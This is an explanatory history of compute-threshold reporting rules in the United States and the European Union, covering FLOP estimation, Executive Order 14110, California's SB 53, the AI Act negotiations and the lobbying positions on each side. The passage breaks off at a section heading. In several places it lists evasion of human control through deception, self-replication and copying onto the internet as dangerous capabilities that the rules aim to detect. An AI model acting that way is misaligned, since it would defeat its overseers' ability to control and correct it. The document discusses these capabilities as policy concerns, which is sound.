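# Advocacy for Compute-Threshold Reporting Requirements in the United States and the European Union

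## Training compute and how a threshold triggers reporting

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer has a legal duty, such as notifying a government, publishing safety documents or reporting accidents. Since 2023, safety groups (non-profit research and campaign organisations mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI) have pressed the United States and the European Union to adopt such rules. Technology companies, trade associations and other critics have objected to the duties, the threshold levels, or the whole idea of regulating by computation. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now have thresholds in statute, but the US federal government has none in force.

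Training compute appeals to regulators mostly because developers can estimate it before a model exists. A model's capabilities can't be tested until it has been trained, but a developer has to book chips months ahead and so knows roughly how much compute the training run will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive interprets the AI Act, add that training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also concedes that this number is an imperfect proxy for capability, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that the link has weakened since 2023.

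### What a FLOP is

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. These steps are arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, which computers store in a format called floating point. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

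*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns against confusing FLOPS with a total count of operations. With a capital S, the abbreviation usually means operations *per second*, which measures a chip's speed. The thresholds in law are totals, which a developer can reach quickly with many chips or slowly with few.

Counting training compute requires some conventions. Many chips do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's public database of AI models, counts as two FLOP. Chips can also work at lower numerical precision to save time, but the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. NVIDIA gives its H100 chip, which is widely used in AI training, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. A developer that moves to the 8-bit format can therefore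 reach a legal threshold in about half the time. California's statute counts integer operations too, so developers cannot avoid its threshold by switching number formats.

### Estimating from the model and its data

The first method needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

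training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Then:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold used in American instruments, so the EU's rules can cover a model that California's do not.

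The formula assumes a "dense" model, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, which can determine whether a model exceeds a reporting threshold. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. If its developer had trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, the Llama figure used here only for comparison, the correct calculation using active parameters would give about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold. Counting all 397 billion parameters would incorrectly put the model well over the threshold, at 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

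### Estimating from the chips

The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It never gets near 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The Llama Team measured about 400 trillion useful operations per second per H100 when it ran 16,384 of them together, a utilisation of 41%. Take that speed, 4 × 10^14, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips:

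- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds
- 2.5 million seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 29 days

At the same speed, Meta's 16,384 chips would need about 67 days of unbroken running to produce Llama's 3.8 × 10^25.

Utilisation is the weak point of a hardware-based estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs, so the hypothetical cluster would take 39 days to reach 10^26 operations at 30% and 23 days at 50%. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model and its data where it can. A developer can use its own chip logs instead of guessing. The Commission accepts either method, or any other, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

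None of this matters for small runs, because they fall far below the thresholds. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters further trained the Qwen model above for legal and tax work, using at most 368 chips at a time and about three weeks for the final run. For that run to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP, each chip would have had to sustain about 1.5 × 10^16 operations per second, some 15 times the H100's 16-bit peak. The team used B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip that is only two to three times as fast as an H100 in that format.

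Outsiders are much less able than developers to determine how much compute a model was trained with. Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, its middling ones to within a factor of ten, and its speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training duration. The EU and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten, so when a company discloses neither the size of its model nor its hardware, an outside estimate may well fail to establish which side of a threshold the model is on. This seems to be the best practical argument for requiring developers to report their training compute.

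### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which computation to count. Llama's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 covers pre-training, the long first stage on general text, but not the later stages that make the model a usable assistant. The Commission wants those stages included, along with nearly everything else that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses another model to generate 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible.

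Developers may exclude safety testing from a model's compute total, since it does not make the model more capable, and experiments that only informed the researchers. They may also exclude the training of a stronger model whose outputs they use to teach a weaker one. This technique, called distillation, passes on much of the stronger model's ability using a fraction of the compute, so a distilled model can be considerably more capable than its own total suggests. The total also excludes inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer its users.

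### From the forecast to the duty

The EU has set out the most detailed procedure. The Commission expects a developer to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps tracking compute during training and after release, and notifies the Commission once it learns that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notice can be brief, but it must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it.

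The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold belongs to its top tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Besides notifying the Commission, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computation used to train it, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the top tier if it judges the model equally capable.

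California's SB 53 leaves less room for dispute because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can't avoid that classification by showing that its model is mediocre. The heavier duties apply only to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million.

Laws of this kind can require quite different things, and much of the later dispute is about which to require. One option is a confidential report that goes only to officials, such as the EU's notice. The 2023 US executive order also relied on reports to the government, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have required companies to tell the department about large training runs and then answer its questions. Officials can learn from such reports about test results and security weaknesses that no company would publish. The public, however, cannot judge whether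 the reports are any good or whether anyone acts on them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Researchers, journalists and competitors can compare the company's conduct with this framework, but the company writes it and will not include its most sensitive findings. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

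Licensing is a much stronger measure than reporting. Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority approves, whereas a reporting rule lets the developer carry on once it has sent its notice, even if the regulator responds slowly or not at all. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a licence for models, though the EU comes closer because its regulator can act after the fact. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

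### The three lines

Three compute thresholds recur in these rules. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), a critique of fixed thresholds, points out that the American rules have settled on the highest.

| Training compute | Instrument | Effect of exceeding it | Time for 100,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Suggests that a model able to generate language, images or video is "general-purpose", with basic documentation and copyright duties | 42 minutes |
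| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission and further safety duties | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2023 US executive order; laws in California, New York and Illinois; draft Great American AI Act in Congress | Varies: reports to government, published safety frameworks, incident reports | 29 days |

None of these figures is a natural boundary. The Commission derived the lowest from eight existing models with about a billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had first proposed 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick.

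### How outsiders influence the rules

That change followed a public consultation, the usual way for outsiders to take part in EU rule-making. The Commission publishes a draft or a list of questions, and companies, researchers and campaigners reply in writing. This consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and covered, among other things, how developers should estimate their compute. The Commission also took advice from member states and a pool of experts. It explained the move to 10^23 by saying that several of its original examples were research models from non-commercial groups. It credited no respondent, so the guidelines do not show whether any submission influenced the change. The nearest equivalent in the United States is the docket comment. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule and invites written submissions to a public file, the docket. It normally has to address the significant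 ones if it issues a final rule. Anyone can read the docket, so it is one of the better records of what each group wanted. State legislatures work more informally. Organisations send position letters to a bill's sponsor and the committees that hear it, stating their support or opposition and often proposing amendments, which can be as specific as the wording of a definition or a different number. If the bill passes, they write again to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

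## The first proposals and the 2023 executive order

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, requested public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA (2023) asked which measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, safe and otherwise trustworthy. It received roughly 1,447 written comments. In their comments, Anthropic and OpenAI supported requiring developers to report very large training runs to the government, and Anthropic suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That October, President Biden signed an executive order with the same threshold.

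### What companies and researchers asked for

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposed a confidential government registry. Before starting a large training run, a developer would tell its home government the model's size and type, the total compute, the expected completion date, the safety plan, the procedures for halting the run and the staff responsible. Anthropic reasoned that new abilities tend to appear in new and larger models, so officials should know when such a model is coming. It called 10^26 FLOP "a plausible bar" for the time being, without explaining how it had arrived at that figure, and said the exact threshold needed more research.

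In the same comment, Anthropic also objected that compute thresholds become outdated quickly, and that rules based mainly on compute would cover either too many models or too few. It would have preferred rules based on what models could do in tests, such as copy themselves onto the internet and earn money, or design a weapon. These tests were still immature, so Anthropic accepted compute as a stopgap.

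OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) went further on enforcement but gave no numerical threshold. It supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and companies that rent out computing power might need licences too. OpenAI called the scale of its own computing resources a "promising basis" for deciding which developers should have extra duties.

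Other businesses saw less need for new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told NTIA that many sectors already had rules and reporting requirements that applied to AI, and that a system's risk depended heavily on where people used it. On that view, health regulators should oversee a hospital's AI and financial regulators should oversee a bank's, regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model.

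Researchers outside the companies made their closest equivalent proposals to the White House science office rather than to NTIA. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, written by some researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit research organisation, and published by GovAI, concentrated on audits and assessments. In a separate filing to the science office, *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues asked for specific regulation of the most advanced models and more government visibility into their development. They warned that it would be hard to define which models to cover. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, wrote to the same office in July. It recommended setting thresholds for "frontier models", tracking the data centres that could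 produce them efficiently, and checking the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute.

### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest case for such rules. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, reporting to regulators, and some means of enforcement. Its 24 authors came from universities, GovAI, CNAS and other research organisations, and from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Not all of them endorsed every claim. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the passage on licensing closely resembles OpenAI's comment of the previous month. Both list the same four licensed industries (air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking) in the same order. The paper is therefore not independent evidence that people outside the industry had reached the same view.

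Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover "frontier AI models", defined as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous abilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out destructive cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They left out narrow systems, such as a model built only to predict how toxic a chemical is, because developers can foresee the dangers of these systems and more targeted laws can address them.

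The definition depends on what a model *could* do. According to the paper, no existing model had abilities this dangerous, but regulators should assume that the next generation might. That led the paper towards a trigger that applies before anyone has tested the model.

They gave several reasons why developers can't simply predict what a model will be able to do. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, and researchers can forecast that error quite well, but the model's performance on a particular task can be much less regular. Several language models had stayed poor at tasks such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi and then improved sharply at a larger scale. A developer could therefore forecast the overall error correctly and still miss a new ability. It also couldn't test for everything, because a general-purpose model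 has too many possible uses.

Other researchers disputed the claim about sudden jumps, arguing that the jumps came from how people scored the tests. If an answer counts only when it is exactly right, a steadily improving model seems to make no progress until it suddenly succeeds. Anderljung and colleagues replied that exact success is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes, and that even where a smoother measure exists, researchers often don't know beforehand which one will predict success. The reply seems fair for regulation, since officials need a forecast rather than a later explanation. Better measurement may still make dangerous abilities more predictable.

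A model can also become more capable after release. Users had found that asking a language model to reason step by step improved its answers, and developers could connect it to search engines and calculators or train it further on specialised data. Tests before release can miss abilities gained in these ways. By the time someone discovers a dangerous ability, copies of the model may be beyond the developer's control. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the model's parameters online in breach of its terms.

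The paper therefore concluded that regulating AI only where people use it, sector by sector, would come too late for some of the worst risks. Regulators also needed information about how AI was being developed. They could get it through voluntary disclosure by companies, required reports, audits, and legal protection for employees who raised concerns. As an example of required reporting, the paper cited US securities law, under which companies must regularly publish financial information. It acknowledged that reports about advanced models would be worth stealing, and advised governments to collect only what they clearly needed and to let few officials see it.

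They were more cautious about licensing. They thought a licence requirement might be excessive for the models of 2023 and should apply only where there was evidence of large-scale risk and weaker rules looked inadequate. The dangers they listed included that licensing might concentrate power in the companies that obtained licences, and that regulators who depended on industry expertise might come to favour industry. They asked governments to consider more reporting immediately, before settling the question of licensing.

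### Compute as a definition

An appendix to the paper discusses how a law might identify these models. One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this test is simple and objective, that developers can apply it before training, and that those above the threshold can probably afford to comply because compute is expensive. They estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. They also suggested exempting all models below the threshold, so that universities and small companies would know they had no obligations.

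The paper predicted that a fixed threshold would become less effective over time. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. The paper suggested lowering the threshold automatically according to how new models perform on standard tests, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A developer could also release a model just under the threshold, and someone else could train it further, taking the total over. Light rules on releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold might address this.

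They also considered defining the regulated group as models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This definition would track capability more directly, but a regulator would have to judge in advance whether a new algorithm or better data made one planned model riskier than another. The authors made no definite recommendation and offered the 10^26 figure as an illustration. Some of them preferred a definition based on whether a developer was trying to push capabilities forward.

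Some campaigners wanted compute thresholds to do much more than trigger a report. *Taking control*, published in October 2023, proposed a "danger threshold" above which governments would regulate development and a higher "moratorium threshold" above which they would forbid it, except for research inside a secure multinational consortium. The moratorium threshold would start at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Anthropic's figure for registration. GPT-4 was already at 22 times that limit, based on the estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP given in *Data-Centric AI Governance*.

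### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and were useful in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

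The definition gives three examples of danger: weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had named all three in July, the last in nearly the same words, along with a fourth, disinformation, which the definition omits.

A company with such a model had to report on:

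- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from physical intrusion and hacking;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The order told the government's standards institute, NIST, to write guidance for red-team tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run those tests in the meantime. It also did not give the department the power to stop a training run or a release, as a licensing system could.

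The definition of a dual-use model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows before training. The order therefore told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and it supplied temporary ones:

| What triggers a report | Temporary line | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | Developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Developer |
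| A computing cluster | Theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses it |
| A foreign customer's training run on a US cloud service | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of that size | Cloud provider, once Commerce had made a rule |

Biological sequence data records the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. Models trained on it can help to design new proteins, and they need far less compute than general language models. At the speed Meta achieved with its H100 chips, about 100 chips could perform 10^23 operations in a month, and a small company could obtain that many. The order did not resolve a mismatch between this lower threshold and its definition. A model trained mainly on biological sequences is hardly trained on "broad data" and may have far fewer than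 tens of billions of parameters.

The cluster test and the general model threshold were better matched, because the test covered facilities that could train a reportable model in about a month. At NVIDIA's 16-bit peak speed for the H100, a cluster reaches 10^20 operations per second with about 101,000 chips. At the 41% utilisation Meta reported, it would take 28 days to perform 10^26 operations. But the order did not specify which number format to use, and counting the chip's 8-bit speed instead would halve the number of chips needed to trigger a report. A company could also stay under the cluster threshold by spreading the same chips over several data centres. Anyone who held a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if nobody was using it to train a large model.

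*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counted towards the 10^26 threshold for models. A developer close to the threshold could have argued that only the initial training counted.

### Where 10^26 came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for the threshold of 10^26 operations, or for the lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 repeats both figures without deriving either. Neither document shows who suggested the figures or whether officials considered alternatives.

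The 10^26 figure was in circulation before the order. Anthropic had proposed it to a Commerce Department agency in June as a threshold for registering training runs, and Anderljung and colleagues used it in July. Their paper comes closest to a published rationale. It said that regulators might begin with models trained using more compute than any model to date, and that estimates suggested 10^26 FLOP would exceed that level. The order and the paper use similar wording on deception, which suggests that the order's drafters knew the paper or a common source, but does not show that they took the number from there.

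The order's general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was about four and a half times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the threshold as designed to capture future developments. It found no publicly known model above the threshold in February 2024, though one model appeared to exceed the separate threshold for biological models. By July, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The Center for Data Innovation identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first model to cross the threshold. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

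*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the threshold arbitrary, and it is in the sense that nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations but not at half that number. But a reporting rule can work without such evidence. Its purpose is to tell officials when a developer uses more compute than anyone has before, so the threshold only has to be a little above the compute used for the largest existing models. It also has to rise as models grow, which is why the Secretary's duty to update it mattered.

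### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act gives the president powers to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs. One provision allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, expressly including for studies of whether industry can support national defence.

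The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, argued that important parts of the order exceeded the president's authority. Its brief cited the Act's definition of national defence, which it considered narrow, and noted that earlier administrations had used the law to deal with tangible problems of production and supply. It said that using the Act to regulate AI would set a bad precedent, because a president who can demand safety information from one industry by calling it important to defence could do the same to many others.

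The Commerce Department made the government's case in its September notice proposing regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). The department said manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and foreign governments were doing the same with their own forces. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing advanced models, or had the hardware to do so, in case it had to stimulate supply. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also had to prepare the defence industry in case adversaries used such models to develop weapons. The department added that the Act includes homeland security in its definition of national defence and ties the industrial base's ability to support defence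 to its international competitiveness.

This case looks strongest for the questions about clusters, planned models and security, which resemble an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. It is weaker for test results on biological weapons or self-replication. The order's critics could fairly answer that those results matter mainly for public safety, and that almost any safety rule would qualify if a possible use by an enemy were enough. But the department claimed only a power to ask questions, and a company that reported alarming results would have complied in full. The objection would have been stronger against a licensing scheme under the same law. It did not apply to the planned reports from cloud providers, which the order based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

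The government used this power on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau later stated that it had collected information on the subjects in section 4.2, but it did not name the companies or describe their answers. The Act forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. In September the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The order also covered planned training, so the survey could reach companies with no finished model above the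 threshold. It is not public whether any company reported a plan to cross 10^26, or what officials did with the answers.

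## How the EU settled on 10^25 operations, 2023–2024

The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when President Biden signed the executive order. The Commission's original draft, proposed in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, regulated AI by its use. It set heavy duties for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters, regardless of how much computation had gone into either. The compute threshold entered the text only in the last three months of negotiation, from October to December 2023.

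A law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each adopts its own version, and the two then negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. In December 2022, the Council adopted a position that included rules for general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk products. Parliament's version, adopted on 14 June 2023, instead placed duties on the developers of the underlying models.

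### Parliament's text of June 2023

Parliament's Article 28b covered every foundation model on the EU market, whatever its size, including open-source models. The AI policy non-profit The Future Society reprinted the article in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and involve independent experts in testing their models. They would also have to run a quality management system and write documentation for companies that built on their models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* adds that developers would have to register each model in an EU database before release.

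Compute played a small part in this text. Developers had to state how much computing power they had used, and a new AI Office would issue guidelines on what counted as "a large training run", but no duty depended on whether a run met that definition.

European companies warned in their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that the text would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty" because it regulated foundation models heavily regardless of what people used them for.

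The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wanted the duties to go further still. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked Parliament and the Council to extend them to all general-purpose AI systems, including ones that plan and act. Outside assessors would examine each developer's documentation and quality management, and developers would have to check how their business customers used the models. They opposed placing different burdens on foundation models and other general-purpose systems, because a developer might temporarily withhold its system from European businesses to stay in the lighter class.

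The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not include a compute threshold in its recommendations for the Act. It did not reject the idea in general, since a separate framework it published in October used 10^26 FLOP as a trigger for one level of safety requirements (Future of Life Institute, 2023). In the EU negotiations, FLI asked for binding duties but not for a particular way of identifying the largest models.

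### The proposals for a stricter upper tier

Two other groups argued for compute as the dividing line. In September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed three tiers. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have the lightest duties, about 14 developers of general-purpose models more, and about ten developers of cutting-edge models the full set. The tiers were meant to reflect how general a model's capabilities were, with training compute as a proxy until someone found a better measure.

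*RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research organisation concerned with global catastrophes, proposed an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which only seven existing models exceeded. Bas thought a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover less risky models, while limiting the rules to a handful of developers could justify making them stricter. The AI Office would then revise the threshold, and could lower it if algorithms improved or raise it if existing models became better understood. Bas acknowledged that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, were dangerous with far less compute, and wanted other tests alongside the threshold.

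The negotiators were also moving toward tiered rules. The Commission orally floated a two-tier approach to foundation models at the trilogue of 2–3 October 2023, according to press accounts relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023). All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and an upper tier would face further obligations such as outside audits.

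Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, set out a version in a note on 17 October. The note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described a class of "very capable foundation models" whose abilities went beyond the state of the art. Their developers would have to let testers approved by the AI Office probe the models before release, set up a risk management system, and undergo regular independent checks after release.

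The Presidency chose compute because nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure such capabilities. It set out the main parts of the final mechanism before anyone had chosen a figure for the threshold. The threshold would match the compute expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the law would cover the leading models once it took effect. The law would presume that any model above the threshold was very capable, and the developer would have to notify the AI Office but could contest the presumption. In exceptional cases, the Office could also add a model below the threshold, particularly after a warning from scientists.

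### What the companies answered

The technology trade association CCIA Europe replied two days later with a letter, *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023). The association called compute an arbitrary criterion and the upper tier a "penalty for success", since a European company would face extra duties just as it grew large enough to compete. It argued that a small company could do great damage too. It also noted that negotiators had spent 18 months on the size threshold in the EU's law on online platforms and still missed some risky services, whereas the AI Act's negotiators had only weeks.

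Google made a more technical case in a paper for officials, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It accepted that larger models were generally more capable if their design, training method and data stayed the same, but in practice all of these kept changing. Small models such as Mistral 7B were performing surprisingly well. Google also argued that the threshold would treat two models trained with equal compute alike, even if one was much safer because only it had carefully checked data and constant safety testing. Google preferred tests of what a model does, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

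The two models are a good argument against using compute to measure how dangerous a model is, but a weaker one against using it to decide which developers must run safety tests, since the careless developer in the example is the one lawmakers would want to reach. Google also conceded that tests of capability were "still very nascent", which was the Presidency's reason for using compute. Until the tests matured, the Presidency wanted a rough threshold that officials could later replace, while Google wanted to work out the tests through voluntary codes.

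Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, joined two smaller companies and a federation of European AI associations in a statement on 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) rejected the definition by FLOP. It claimed that the number of operations showed that a model was large, but had no bearing on its risk and did not correlate with its capability. This went well beyond Google's position and contradicted research Bas had cited, which showed a strong correlation between compute and performance. The statement also spelled out FLOPS as operations per second, confusing a total with a speed. Its objection that the figure would need constant updating was better founded.

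The signatories still accepted outside testing for some models, but wanted the requirement to depend on whether a model was open. Developers would have no further duties if they published their model, an account of its risks and a guide to responsible use. Developers of closed models would face external testing before release and independent audits afterward. Bas, by contrast, had argued that testing matters most for open models at the frontier, because developers can no longer control how people use a model once they have published it.

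### The French, German and Italian paper

In November the largest member states turned against binding rules for models of any size. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that France and Germany led the resistance, arguing that the Act would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly cut a meeting short in response. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said he would have put the Act's chances at no more than 10% when they left the room. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes the change of position to pressure from the countries' own AI companies.

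France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative in a joint paper. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) quotes its central phrase, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish information sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. A European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions would not apply at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). The three governments wanted the law itself to regulate applications of AI, as the Commission's original proposal had.

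Trade bodies made the same point. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) published a joint letter on 23 November objecting that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". Four days later, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a statement by several technology associations, criticised the proposals for unclear definitions and for departing from the Act's focus on risk.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that voluntary codes could not replace law. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* warned that exempting foundation models would turn the Act into a "paper tiger", and that control had to begin with the model's developer rather than the businesses that used it. Support for binding duties went well beyond safety groups. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and groups from the creative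 industries among those demanding requirements, and noted that several favoured tiers. The Mozilla Foundation sought a middle ground in *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which lobbies for small technology firms, backed tiers as good for such firms in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. These organisations wanted enforceable duties for the largest developers, which is different from The Future Society's and Bas's case for drawing the line by compute.

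The concern for Mistral and Aleph Alpha was a reasonable objection to Parliament's text, which covered everyone, but a weaker one to the tiered proposals. The Future Society's December analysis names six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither European company is among them, so a threshold at that level or higher would have put the heavier duties on their foreign competitors. The European companies could still worry about reaching the threshold later, which was CCIA Europe's argument.

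### From 10^26 to 10^25

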